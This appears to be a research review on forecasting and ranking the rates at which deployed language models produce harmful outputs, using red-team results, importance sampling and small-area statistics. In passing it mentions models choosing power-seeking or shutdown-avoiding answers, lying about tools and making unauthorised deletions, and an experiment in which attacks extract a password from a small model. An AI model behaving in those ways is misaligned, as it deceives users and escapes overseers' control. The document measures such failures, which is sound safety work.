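Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful reply, which a developer can calculate without sampling, but real failures can take many forms. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 replies per prompt and counted any reply that contained a key piece of information. The average error was a factor of 1.5, but the method had to start from failures common enough to appear in a few hundred replies.

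The researchers also forecast how system prompts (the developer's instructions to a model) would affect the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports an average error of 0.05 in the predicted probability, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model's choice between two given answers is much easier to measure than its behaviour in a long task, so this is weak evidence about real misconduct.

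In an experiment closer to ranking, Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose which of two AI red-teamers would find the more dangerous prompt with the same amount of computing. These choices were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%. If comparisons between harm categories were no more reliable, a team would get about one in five wrong even when the probabilities differed by that much.

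Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by using importance sampling to estimate the failure probability of each of their 7,725 rewritten requests. Using 30% of the rewrites, they accurately predicted how bad the worst of the rest would be. But they split the rewrites at random, so both sets contained versions of mostly the same requests. Requests from new users with different aims would be a harder test.

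### Why forecasts can be too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum showed that the forecasts tend to be too high even when the scores follow a perfectly straight line. This is partly because random scatter in the top ten scores flattens the fitted line, so it reaches $1/n$ at too high a score. On average, a forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test set is as high as the correct forecast for one about 460 times its size, though for safety a forecast that is too high is better than one that is too low.

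The forecast can be much too low if the test set misses a rare group of prompts on which the model often fails. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of prompts that belong to this group, $m$ the size of the test set and $n$ the size of the deployment. The probability that the group is absent from the test but present in deployment is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right] \approx e^{-m\varepsilon}\left(1-e^{-n\varepsilon}\right)$$

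If one prompt in 5,000 belongs to the group, a test set of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none from the group, while a deployment of 100,000 prompts will almost certainly contain some. By the rule of three, the team would need about 15,000 test prompts to reduce the chance of missing the group to 5%. Extrapolation doesn't remove this requirement, because the scores of ordinary prompts contain no information about a group that behaves differently.

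Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated the problem by telling a small model to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract it, and a few were much stronger attacks generated by a computer search. In one illustrative case, the forecast chance that the worst prompt would extract the password was 35%, but the actual chance was 93%.

They then trained the model to make its failures easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only about 1.4-fold for one with 8 billion, where the forecasts were already better. The rare attacks were in the training data, so the method may not help with a group of prompts that nobody has thought of.

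The size and direction of the error also depend on what a team measures. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 WildChat conversations to forecast several properties of 50,000, including reply length and toxicity. Some forecasts were too low and others were far too high. These properties aren't harm rates, but if harm categories vary as much, ranking two harms by their forecasts could put them in the wrong order even when neither test set missed anything.

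### From failure probabilities to a ranking

To rank harms by frequency, a team needs the average failure probability in each category, not the failure probability of the worst prompt. Suppose one weapons prompt in 100,000 makes the model give weapons instructions half the time, and the others never do. Meanwhile, every fraud prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting harmful help. The worst weapons prompt is 5,000 times as likely to cause a failure as the worst fraud prompt, but if both kinds of prompt are equally common, harmful help with fraud occurs 20 times as often.

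Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one reply in a deployment contains the harmful text. With 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

The team then has to multiply the average failure probability by the number of attempts, as it would with an attack success rate. This can rank harms that are too rare to count, as in this invented example:

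| Harm category | Requests per 100,000 turns | Average failure probability | Cases per billion turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons instructions | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Help with fraud | 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |

A sample of 100,000 turns would almost certainly contain no cases of either harm, but it would contain about 2 weapons requests and 50 fraud requests. A team could therefore count the requests in its logs and use importance sampling to estimate how often the model fails on them. But if either estimated failure rate is off by a factor of ten, the ranking of the two harms could easily reverse.

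The order might not matter much to a team that can't accept a single case of either harm. Over a billion turns, the chance of at least one case is 86% for weapons instructions and over 99% for fraud.

These estimates are best made from a random sample of real requests, because dangerous wordings then appear about as often as users send them. Suppose a team finds 20 requests for one type of harm in 100,000 turns, and the model refused them all. If importance sampling gives an average failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for those requests, the estimated incidence rate is 0.002 per 100,000 turns. That figure would be far too low if the 20 requests happened not to include a wording that often gets the model to comply.

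Angell and colleagues haven't estimated failure rates on realistic everyday prompts, though they consider it an extremely valuable next step. They tested single replies from models that don't reason before answering. For coding agents, a team would also have to simulate files and tools realistically, as it does when replaying conversations. The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as ChatGPT.

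## How can weak signals be combined into one estimate per category?

A safety team might have a handful of cases from its logs, a count of attempts, some red-team results and a set of replayed conversations, and each could give a different ranking of the harms. Small-area estimation combines these signals by using them to predict each category's rate, then averaging that prediction with the rate observed directly in the logs. The observed rate gets more weight when the sample is large enough to contain many cases.

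Statisticians developed small area estimation for places, but Pfeffermann (2013), in *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation*, notes that the "areas" can also be groups of people or types of industry. Harm categories would qualify too, since an area counts as "small" when its sample is small. Pfeffermann also warns that even the most elaborate model helps little unless the other data predict the quantity of interest well, so the method can't produce a good ranking from signals that predict poorly.

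### Incomes in small places

The best-known version comes from Fay and Herriot's 1979 paper, *Estimates of Income for Small Places*. They wanted to estimate incomes in places with fewer than 1,000 people, according to *Bayesian Hierarchical Models For Multi-type Survey Data Using Spatially Correlated Covariates* (Nandy, Holan and colleagues, 2022). Samples from places that small give very noisy averages, so Fay and Herriot also used administrative records and census data.

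Their model has two equations. One describes the direct estimate $z_i$ for place $i$:

$$z_i = \theta_i + e_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the true value and $e_i$ is the sampling error, which has variance $D_i$. The other equation is the *linking model*, which predicts the true value from the other data:

$$\theta_i = x_i\beta + v_i$$

The *covariates* $x_i$ are the known facts about the place, such as its tax records, and $\beta$ holds the regression coefficients. The area effect $v_i$ is whatever the covariates fail to explain, and it has variance $A$. The best estimate is a weighted average of the direct estimate and the prediction:

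$$\hat\theta_i = \gamma_i z_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,x_i\beta, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{A}{A+D_i}$$

Suppose a village's sample gives an average income of $14,000, with a standard error of $3,000. The covariates predict $10,000, and such predictions are typically off by $1,500. The direct estimate gets a weight of 1,500²/(1,500² + 3,000²) = 20%, so the combined estimate is $10,800. In a town with the same direct estimate and prediction but a standard error of $500, the weight is 90% and the combined estimate is $13,600.

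This is called *shrinkage*. The formula pulls each direct estimate towards its prediction, and pulls the noisiest estimates the most. *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2024) explains that Fay and Herriot adapted the formula from the James-Stein estimator. That estimator grew out of a 1950s finding that, when three or more averages are estimated at once, shrinking them all can reduce their total squared error. The guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate for one unusual place can still get worse.

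The US Census Bureau uses this approach to estimate poverty in every county each year. *Fully Bayesian Benchmarking for Small Area Models with Count Data* (Bhowmick, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Bureau combines its main household survey with tax returns, food-aid records and census figures. The Bureau publishes one-year direct estimates from that survey only for counties with at least 65,000 people, but federal programmes need figures for every county to allocate funds.

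### Why zeros break the model

The Fay-Herriot model needs a sampling variance for each area. For a rate $p$ measured in $N$ turns, the usual estimate is $p(1-p)/N$. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* that this formula gives zero when the estimated rate is zero. The weight on the direct estimate, $\gamma_i$, is then 1, so the indirect signals have no effect. A harm with no cases in 10,000 turns would get an estimate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

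Small counts cause a milder form of the same problem. One case in 10,000 turns gives a rate of 10 per 100,000 with a standard error of 10, while four cases give a rate of 40 with a standard error of 20. The formula therefore gives more weight to counts that are low by chance than to those that are high by chance. Taking logarithms, as Fay and Herriot did, doesn't help with zeros, and the log-scale model that Bhowmick and colleagues use for poverty counts leaves them out.

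Zeros are common. *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation* (Wakefield, Jiang and Wu, 2026) examines wasting (low weight for height) among young children in 115 districts of Zambia. The usual formula failed in 24 districts. In one of these, Kapiri Mposhi, none of the 160 sampled children were wasted, although the national rate was 4.2%.

One remedy is to smooth the variances before fitting the model, by computing each from a predicted rate instead of the observed one. If the signals predict 12 cases of a harm per 100,000 turns, a sample of 10,000 turns should contain 1.2 cases on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The standard error is then about 11 per 100,000, whether the team finds no cases or three.

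Another method is to add imaginary data. Where the formula failed, Wakefield and colleagues added one "phantom" cluster of households to each affected urban or rural part of a district, and gave it the national urban or rural rate of wasting. This can change a ranking considerably. In Lavushimanda district, the survey had sampled two clusters, with 2 of 22 children wasted in one and 3 of 33 in the other. The rate was the same in both, 9.1%, so the formula gave a variance of zero. The unmodified analysis treated the district as missing and predicted a rate of 5.1% from its neighbours, which ranked it 35th. With the phantom cluster, the estimate was 7.4% and the district ranked seventh.

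For rare harms, the imaginary data need to differ between categories. The average rate of the nine ChatGPT harms is about 30 per 100,000. If a team added 10,000 imaginary turns at that rate to 10,000 real turns with no self-harm cases, it would estimate about 15 self-harm cases per 100,000, four times the measured rate of 3.7. Every other category with no cases would also get 15, so those categories would still be tied.

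### A model for counts

The third remedy is to model the counts. Epidemiologists do this in *disease mapping*, which estimates the rate of a disease in each district. In 1987 Clayton and Kaldor published a version that has become standard. It models the number of cases in each district with a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for rare events, so it treats a count of zero, and the uncertainty around it, like any other count.

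The same model can be used for harms, with the indirect signals as covariates. A linking model might be

$$\log m_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log s_{i1} + \beta_2 \log s_{i2}$$

where $m_i$ is the predicted rate for category $i$, $s_{i1}$ might be its rate in replayed conversations, and $s_{i2}$ the number of attempts multiplied by the red team's success rate. A signal can still be zero, as when a model passes every test prompt in a category, so the team would have to add a small amount to it first.

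Real rates vary around the predicted ones, and the model describes this variation with a gamma distribution, which allows only positive rates. If the team finds $y$ cases in $N$ turns, the estimated rate is

$$\hat r = \frac{a + y}{a/m + N}$$

The number $a$ measures how well the signals predict real rates. The formula treats the signals as an earlier sample of $a/m$ turns that contained $a$ cases, and adds the real sample to it. With $a = 2$, the real rate is between 0.12 and 2.8 times the predicted rate 95% of the time. With $a = 0.5$, the 95% range widens to between 0.001 and 5 times the predicted rate.

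Two harms, A and B, might each have no cases in 10,000 turns, while the signals predict rates of 12 per 100,000 for A and 2 per 100,000 for B.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate per 100,000 | 12 | 2 |
| Imaginary turns, $a = 2$ | 16,667 | 100,000 |
| Estimated rate, $a = 2$ | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Imaginary turns, $a = 0.5$ | 4,167 | 25,000 |
| Estimated rate, $a = 0.5$ | 3.5 | 1.4 |

For harm A with $a = 2$, finding no cases lowers the estimate from 12 per 100,000 to 2/(16,667 + 10,000), or 7.5 per 100,000. The drop is limited because a sample of 10,000 turns would contain few cases anyway. The estimate for harm B hardly changes, since the team expected only 0.2 cases.

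If harm A stays at zero cases, harm B needs seven to overtake it when $a = 2$. With six, harm B's estimate is 7.3 per 100,000, just below harm A's 7.5. When $a = 0.5$, a single case is enough, because it raises harm B's estimate to 4.3, above harm A's 3.5.

When two harms both have no cases in samples of the same size, and $a$ is the same for both, the one with the higher predicted rate gets the higher estimate, so the signals alone determine their order. The counts affect the order only when the sample sizes differ. If the team had graded 100,000 turns for harm A and found no cases, its estimate would be 1.7 per 100,000, slightly below harm B's 1.8. This result is more sensible than the one from adding half a case to every count.

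If nobody has graded any turns for a category, $N$ is zero and the estimate is $m$. *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review, describes the same situation for areas without a sample, where statisticians can't make a direct estimate and have to use information from related areas.

The formula is closely related to Fay and Herriot's. If the sampling variance is $m/N$ and the area effect has a variance of $m^2/a$, their weighted average gives the same estimate. The weight on the prediction is $a/(a + Nm)$, where $Nm$ is the number of cases the team expected to find. For harm A with $a = 2$, that is 2/(2 + 1.2), or 62.5%. The count model describes the uncertainty better, because a normal distribution would include negative rates. Under the count model, the plausible rates run from about 0.9 to 21 per 100,000 for harm A and from 0.2 to 5 for harm B.

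These estimates can also be used directly to rank the two harms by expected harm. With raw counts of zero, both would score zero, however severe they are. With the combined estimates, harm B ranks above harm A if its severity weight is more than about four times as large.

### How far to trust the signals

The choice of $a$ can matter more than the counts. Suppose two harms have true rates of 12 and 4 per 100,000, and the team grades 10,000 turns for each. The table shows how often the team would rank them correctly if the signals predicted exactly those rates, and if they predicted the two rates swapped.

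| Method | Signals correct | Signals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Counts alone | 57% (31% tied) | 57% (31% tied) |
| Combined, $a = 0.5$ | 88% | 56% |
| Combined, $a = 2$ | 99.8% | 8% |

With $a = 2$, the ranking is nearly always as good or as bad as the signals. With $a = 0.5$, good signals still help a lot. Reversed signals leave the chance of a right order about the same, but they turn ties into mistakes, so the order is wrong 44% of the time instead of 12%.

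A team therefore needs evidence about $a$, and categories with no cases provide almost none. It has to check how far the real rates are from the predicted ones in categories that do have counts. A simple method is to divide each real rate by its predicted rate, then set $a$ to the square of the ratios' mean divided by their variance. If the ratios are similar, the variance is small and $a$ is large.

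The next table does this for the nine ChatGPT harms, with new calculations based on the GPT-5.4 rates and forecasts that Williams and colleagues published.

| Source of the predicted rate | $a$ from all nine harms | $a$ without extremism |
|---|---|---|
| The same rate for every harm | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The previous model's rate | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Deployment simulation | 3.1 | 11.6 |

The first row shows the team's result with no signal. Both real signals do better, and simulation does best. But leaving out extremism, which occurred several times as often as either signal predicted, makes $a$ almost four times as large. A team that used the right-hand column would therefore trust its signals far more than one that used the middle column. Nine categories are too few to show which column is more accurate.

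The team should at least try several plausible values of $a$. If the order of two harms changes within that range, the data don't determine which one ranks higher.

### Few categories, and rare ones may be different

The Census Bureau can fit its linking model to more than 3,000 counties, but a safety team may have only 20 categories, half of them with no cases. Each extra signal adds a coefficient to estimate. With three signals, the model has four coefficients, plus $a$, and a team could easily find values that fit nine categories well by chance but predict a tenth badly.

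Combining signals before fitting a model reduces the data needed. Multiplying attempts by their success rate already gives a predicted rate, so the model doesn't need a separate coefficient for each number. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* does something similar when it weights benchmark failure rates by real-world prevalence. Statisticians would call the result a *synthetic* estimate, because it is a prediction with no direct count to correct it. Pfeffermann notes that synthetic estimates vary little from sample to sample but can be badly biased if the relationship differs between areas.

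A team could also pool results from several models. OpenAI measured the nine harms in four models, which gives 36 rates instead of nine. The rates aren't independent, since signals that underestimate a harm in one model will probably underestimate it in the others, but they would still show whether extremism was an isolated surprise.

A more serious problem is that the team learns from common harms and applies the result to rare ones. The seven more common ChatGPT harms alone give simulation an $a$ of about 19. At that value, the chance of a miss as large as the one for extremism (a forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 and a real rate of 4.6) would be below 1 in 100,000. The miss was that large partly because forecasts for rare harms are based on very few cases. The team would probably do better to assume a smaller $a$ for rare categories than the common ones suggest.

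Even a well-chosen $a$ treats every surprising count the same way. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that, for a given sampling variance, the standard Fay-Herriot model shrinks a truly unusual area as much as a noisy one. The Poisson-gamma model has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, harm B needed seven cases to overtake harm A, but three cases would already be a 1-in-360 event if the signals were as good as the model assumed. After three cases, the team should doubt its signals for harm B rather than wait for four more.

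A horseshoe prior is a different assumption about the area effects, which shrinks most of them strongly towards zero but barely shrinks very large ones. That would help with a harm that is much more common than predicted. It wouldn't help with one that is much rarer than predicted, because a count of zero is likely whether or not the prediction is right. Even if harm A's real rate were a tenth of the predicted 12 per 100,000, its log sample would usually look the same as if its signals were right.

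### Errors in the signals

The original Fay-Herriot model assumes the covariates contain no errors. That is reasonable for a complete set of tax records but not for a red-team success rate based on a few requests. Nandy and colleagues report that ignoring such errors tends to weaken the estimated link between a covariate and the outcome and can make predictions unreliable.

Ybarra and Lohr (2008) worked out how to account for the errors. *A Spatial Fay-Herriot Model* (Markwitz, Moretti and Salvatore, 2026), which extends their work, explains that if the errors are large enough, ignoring them can give worse results than using the direct estimates alone.

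For example, suppose the sampling error of a direct estimate has a variance of 3, true values vary around a perfect prediction with a variance of 1, and errors in the signals add a variance of 6. If the team ignores the errors in the signals, it gives the direct estimate a weight of 1/(1 + 3) = 25%, and the combined estimate has a mean squared error of about 4.1, compared with 3 for the direct estimate alone. If the team includes those errors, the weight rises to (1 + 6)/(1 + 6 + 3) = 70% and the mean squared error falls to 2.1, so the noisy signals improve the estimate when the team gives them less weight.

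Ybarra and Lohr used their method to estimate health measures for small groups of Americans from a national examination survey, with a separate interview survey as the covariate. Nandy and colleagues say the interviews made these estimates considerably more precise, even though the interviews also contained errors.

When the signals are about equally noisy in every category, a value of $a$ learned from real rates already accounts for the signals' errors. If the noise varies, $a$ should be smaller where the signal is noisier. For example, if a red team tried 100 different fraud requests but only one intellectual property request, $a$ should be much smaller for the intellectual property success rate.

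The number of prompts can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) found in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* that many test prompts are so alike that they add little new information. Treating them as independent overstated the effective number of prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the top of that range, the real standard error is about 2.4 times the reported one.

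Repeating similar prompts can also shift the success rate. For one type of attack on Mamba-2.8B, a small model, the plain average was 31%. When Llewellyn and colleagues grouped similar prompts and gave each group equal weight, the rate fell to 25–26%, or to 20% when people did the grouping.

### Signals that share a grader

The standard correction for noisy covariates also assumes that their errors are unrelated to the errors in the direct estimates. This assumption fails when both rely on the same grader.

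A self-harm grader that wrongly flags many harmless turns will inflate the rate in the logs and in a faithful replay by about the same amount. The two sources then agree, so the combined estimate looks well supported even though it is too high.

Agreement of this kind also makes $a$ too large. In the table for the nine ChatGPT harms, the same graders produced the real rates and both sets of predictions, so those values of $a$ measure how well the signals predict the graders' later verdicts. The values could be much lower if people gave the verdicts.

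Two signals can also share errors. Averaging two independent, equally noisy signals halves the error variance, but if one grader scored both and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by only a tenth. A linking model that uses a replay, a test-prompt score and a red-team result, all from the same grader, could therefore have little more information than if it used only one.

The cheapest fix is again to have people read the flagged turns from the logs, so that the same false alarms no longer affect both the logs and the signals. Comparing the signals with the counts then gives a more accurate value of $a$. If the budget allows, using a different grader for the red-team results would also make their errors less like those in the logs.

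### Harms have no obvious neighbours

Another advantage of places over harms is that nearby districts tend to resemble one another. Dong and colleagues recommend a model that splits each area effect into a part shared with neighbouring areas and a part unique to that area. This helps most where the covariates are poor, because the estimate for a district with hardly any data can be based partly on the districts around it.

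A team could use its own list of harms in place of a map, treating categories under the same heading as neighbours. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) does this for AI evaluations by adding the levels of a taxonomy (categories within categories) to the Fay-Herriot model. An unusual result in one category can then shift the estimates for others in the same branch.

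Judging by the nine ChatGPT harms, this would help in some cases and mislead in others. Harassment and hate are related, and both are fairly common, at 63.4 and 39.0 per 100,000. Violent wrongdoing and forbidden depictions of violence also have similar rates, at 15.9 and 13.7. But sexual content is nine times as common as sexual content involving minors. If the team had no cases involving minors and pulled its estimate for that category towards the rate for sexual content, it would rank the harm far too high.

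Policy teams group harms by subject, but two harms on the same subject can differ greatly in how many people seek them and how firmly the model refuses. It might work better to group harms by how they arise, for example by separating failures that nobody asked for, such as lying about tools, from content that users deliberately request. But with so few known rates, it would be hard to show that any grouping was better than none.

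### Matching a known total

A team can often estimate the total rate for several categories much more precisely than the rate for each one. The nine ChatGPT harms together occur about 274 times per 100,000 turns, so a sample of 10,000 turns should contain about 27 cases. The estimated total would then have a standard error of about 19%. Statisticians adjust small-area estimates to agree with a reliable total, a method called *benchmarking* (unrelated to AI benchmarks).

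The simplest adjustment multiplies every estimate by the same factor. If the estimates add up to 400 per 100,000 and the measured total is 274, the team multiplies each by 0.685. This corrects the overall level of the rates but doesn't change their ranking.

Separate totals for separate groups can change the order. In this invented example, the direct counts show that the two crime categories together occur 6 times per 100,000 turns, and the two abuse categories 16 times:

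| Category | Group | Combined estimate | After matching the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Crime | 8 | 4 |
| Threats | Abuse | 5 | 10 |
| Weapons | Crime | 4 | 2 |
| Slurs | Abuse | 3 | 6 |

Fraud falls from first place to third, and slurs rise from last to second. Bhowmick and colleagues discuss the same idea for poverty, where each county's figures for children under 5 and for older children should add up to its figure for all children.

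A group's total is a weak check on the estimates for its rarest harms. Extremism and self-harm make up 8.3 of the 274 cases per 100,000. The standard error of the total is about 52 per 100,000, more than six times their combined rate, so matching the total can't show whether either estimate is right. A group made up only of rare harms would provide a better check, but estimating its total would take a much larger sample.

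The number of turns with any harm can be smaller than the sum of the categories, because one turn can contain both harassment and hate. A team that works with logarithms also has to match the total on the original scale, because rates whose logarithms have the right average can still add up to the wrong number. Bhowmick and colleagues build the total into the model, so that every plausible set of rates adds up to it. If one category's rate is higher than expected, the others have to be lower, and the uncertainty ranges take this into account.

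### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Researchers already use related methods to score AI systems. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, published *HiBayES*, a framework and software package for evaluations with several levels, such as questions within subjects within domains. It shares information between levels, so a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for another. They designed it to work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which would suit a short red-team exercise. However, they mainly want to estimate what models can do, rather than how often models cause harm.

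Llewellyn and colleagues work closer to safety, estimating how often four kinds of attack succeed. Grouping similar prompts reduced their average error by 4–73% compared with simpler methods. Their estimates are success rates per attack, so a team would still have to multiply them by the number of attempts in real use. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) also draws on small-area estimation, for tests with little data per topic.

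*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* comes closest to what a safety team needs, because it applies the Fay-Herriot model to many narrow categories with few labels in each. It also warns that the model's two main assumptions, normally distributed sampling error and a correct linking model, matter most in the smallest categories, whose estimates depend most on data from the other categories. The normal approximation would be least accurate for harms with no cases at all.

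No published work appears to rank harm categories by incidence rate in this way, with log counts as the direct estimates and indirect signals as covariates. The reasons to try it are statistical theory and the method's long record with geographic areas. Those applications usually have better covariates, and far more areas than there are harm categories.

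## How should the ranking be stated and checked?

Sorting harms by their combined estimates ignores how uncertain each estimate is. The best order also depends on what the team wants to use the ranking for, and some harms will be too close together to rank.

### Why sorting can mislead

Raw rates tend to put poorly measured harms at the top or bottom of a list. Suppose a harm occurs 10 times per 100,000 turns and a team has graded 5,000 turns for it. The team will find no cases 61% of the time, which gives a raw rate of zero. If it finds one or more, the raw rate will be at least 20 per 100,000, twice the true rate.

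*Prior Distributions for Ranking Problems* (Kenney, He and Gu, 2018) illustrates this with fair coins. Among 100 coins tossed six times each, one or two will probably land heads every time, but among 100 coins tossed ten times each, probably none will. The coins with fewer tosses therefore lead the ranking, although all the coins are identical.

Shrinkage reduces this problem but can hide a harm that deserves attention. In this invented example, the signals predict a rate of 10 per 100,000 for both harms, and the team trusts them moderately (*a* = 2 in the Poisson-gamma model):

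| | Poorly measured harm | Well-measured harm |
|---|---|---|
| Turns graded | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Cases found | 2 | 20 |
| Raw rate per 100,000 | 40 | 20 |
| Combined estimate | 16 | 18 |
| Chance of being the more common | 35% | 65% |
| Chance that the rate is above 30 | 6% | 0.5% |

The well-measured harm ranks first on the combined estimates, and it is probably the more common of the two. But the poorly measured harm is about 12 times as likely to have a rate above 30, so a team looking for very common harms should check it first.

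Henderson and Newton's *Making the cut* (2015) found that ranking by raw estimates fills the top of a list with poorly measured items, while ranking by significance tests fills it with well-measured ones. Ranking by shrunken estimates also favours well-measured items, though less strongly.

The method matters little when a team has measured everything about equally well. In *Shrink Responsibly*, Hull and Kolesár (2026) estimated how much 172 school grades in North Carolina improved pupils' test scores. When they selected the top and bottom quarters, switching from raw to shrunken estimates changed the status of only six grades.

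### Expected ranks and top lists

A *posterior expected rank* is a category's average position over all the rates that remain plausible. Nan Laird and Thomas Louis proposed it in 1989. As Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, explain, it can be calculated by comparing two categories at a time. If rank 1 is the most common harm, the expected rank of category $i$ is

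$$\bar R_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} P(r_j > r_i \mid \text{data})$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the true rates. Each probability is the chance that another harm is more common.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each of three harms has only two plausible rates:

| Harm category | Plausible rates per 100,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | 12 or 8, equally likely | 10.0 |
| Help with stalking | 11 or 7, equally likely | 9.0 |
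| Unauthorised deletions | 30 (45% likely) or 2 (55% likely) | 14.6 |

Fraud is more common than stalking unless its rate is 8 and stalking's is 11, so the chance is 75%. Deletions have a 45% chance of being more common than fraud, and the same chance of being more common than stalking. Fraud's expected rank is therefore 1 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 1.70. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Harm category | Expected rank | Chance of being first | Chance of being in the top two |
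|---|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | 1.70 | 41% | 89% |
| Help with stalking | 2.20 | 14% | 66% |
| Unauthorised deletions | 2.10 | 45% | 45% |

Deletions have the highest average rate and are the most likely to rank first, but they are the least likely to rank in the top two.

If the team can fix only one harm and wants to prevent as many cases as possible, it should choose deletions, which have the highest average rate. Kenney and colleagues explain that sorting by average is the best rule when the loss is the difference in true value between the items a team should have picked and the items it picked.

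If the team wants a full list with every harm as close as possible to its true position, it should sort by expected rank, which minimises the squared errors in the ranks. This puts fraud first. Henderson and Hartman (2025) point out in *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* that sorting shrunken estimates is often worse by this standard. However, squared error in the ranks counts a swap between nearly equal rates as heavily as a swap between very different ones.

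If the team will monitor two harms closely and wants them to be the two most common, it should rank harms by their chance of being in the top two. It would then pick fraud and stalking, and leave out deletions.

Henderson and Hartman also suggest choosing the underlying model's coefficients to minimise the estimated ranking error. The usual methods give the most influence over the coefficients to well-measured items, which in a linking model for harms would mostly be the common ones. In simulations, minimising ranking error consistently gave better rankings, and the approach is meant to help most when the model is partly wrong.

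### r-values

A ranking by top-*k* probability depends on *k*, the length of the list, and different readers may want different lengths. Henderson and Newton developed the *r-value* for this situation. The method calculates each item's chance of truly belonging in the top group for every possible list length. An item's r-value is the smallest top fraction for which its chance is high enough to put it on the list. An r-value of 0.05 means the item first makes the list when the list covers the top 5%.

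Under certain conditions, ranking by r-value gives the greatest expected overlap with the true top group at every list length. The three-harm example doesn't meet those conditions, because deletions are the best choice for a list of one but aren't in the best list of two, and no single ranking can produce both lists.

Henderson and Newton tried r-values on free throws by 461 professional basketball players. Thirteen players had perfect records, but their median number of attempts was only 4, compared with 82 for the whole league. The broadcaster ESPN avoids this problem by ranking only players with at least 125 successful throws. That rule excluded Ray Allen, who made 105 of 116 attempts, but r-values could rank him with everyone else.

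The method suits collections of hundreds or thousands of items. With 20 harm categories, it would be simpler to report each category's chance of being in the top three and the top five.

All these methods depend on the assumed spread of true rates. Henderson and Newton found that r-values performed worse when extreme values were more common than the model assumed. Kenney and colleagues recommend an exponential distribution over a normal one for sorting by average, because a normal distribution can discount real extremes too heavily. The gamma distribution used for harm rates has a tail similar to the exponential's, which may still be too thin for surprises as large as extremism in GPT-5.4.

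### Rank intervals

A single position also doesn't show how uncertain the ranking is. To show that uncertainty, a team can draw one plausible rate for each category, sort the categories by rate, and repeat the process thousands of times. A category's *rank interval* is the range that contains its position in 95% of the draws.

The intervals around school and hospital ranks are often wide. *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* found that the ranks of nine British units had wide, overlapping intervals and changed substantially over six years. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter called institutional ranks "extremely unreliable" and warned that small clinics could be unfairly blamed or credited. Public Finance reported that George Leckie and Harvey Goldstein, who studied English school league tables, could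 identify only a handful of schools as better or worse than average.

Better data about the institutions doesn't necessarily solve this. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) supported adjusting schools' results for their pupils' earlier attainment, but argued that adjusted tables keep many of the faults of unadjusted ones. They wanted analysts to show the uncertainty in every result. They also noted that newspapers tended to rank hospitals immediately and look closely at the apparent best and worst.

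### Grades that leave close pairs unranked

A team can avoid false precision by giving harms the same grade when it can't tell which is more common. Hull and Kolesár describe a rule for this, based on work by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. The team earns $1-\kappa$ for each pair it ranks correctly, pays $\kappa$ for each pair it ranks wrongly, and gets nothing for a pair with the same grade. If an order has probability $\pi$ of being right, the expected gain from ranking that pair is

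$$\pi(1-\kappa) - (1-\pi)\kappa = \pi - \kappa$$

With $\kappa$ = 0.95, the penalty for a wrong order is 19 times the reward for a correct one, so ranking a single pair is worthwhile only if the order is at least 95% likely to be right.

The next table applies this rule to the nine ChatGPT harms. Its figures are new calculations that treat the published GPT-5.4 rates as counts from 700,000 turns. They include only sampling error and assume the graders are correct.

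| Harm category | Rate per 100,000 | Expected rank | Grade, $\kappa$ = 0.75 | Grade, $\kappa$ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 4.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 5.2 | 5 | 4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 6.0 | 6 | 4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 6.6 | 6 | 4 |
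| Extremism | 4.6 | 8.2 | 7 | 5 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 8.8 | 8 | 5 |

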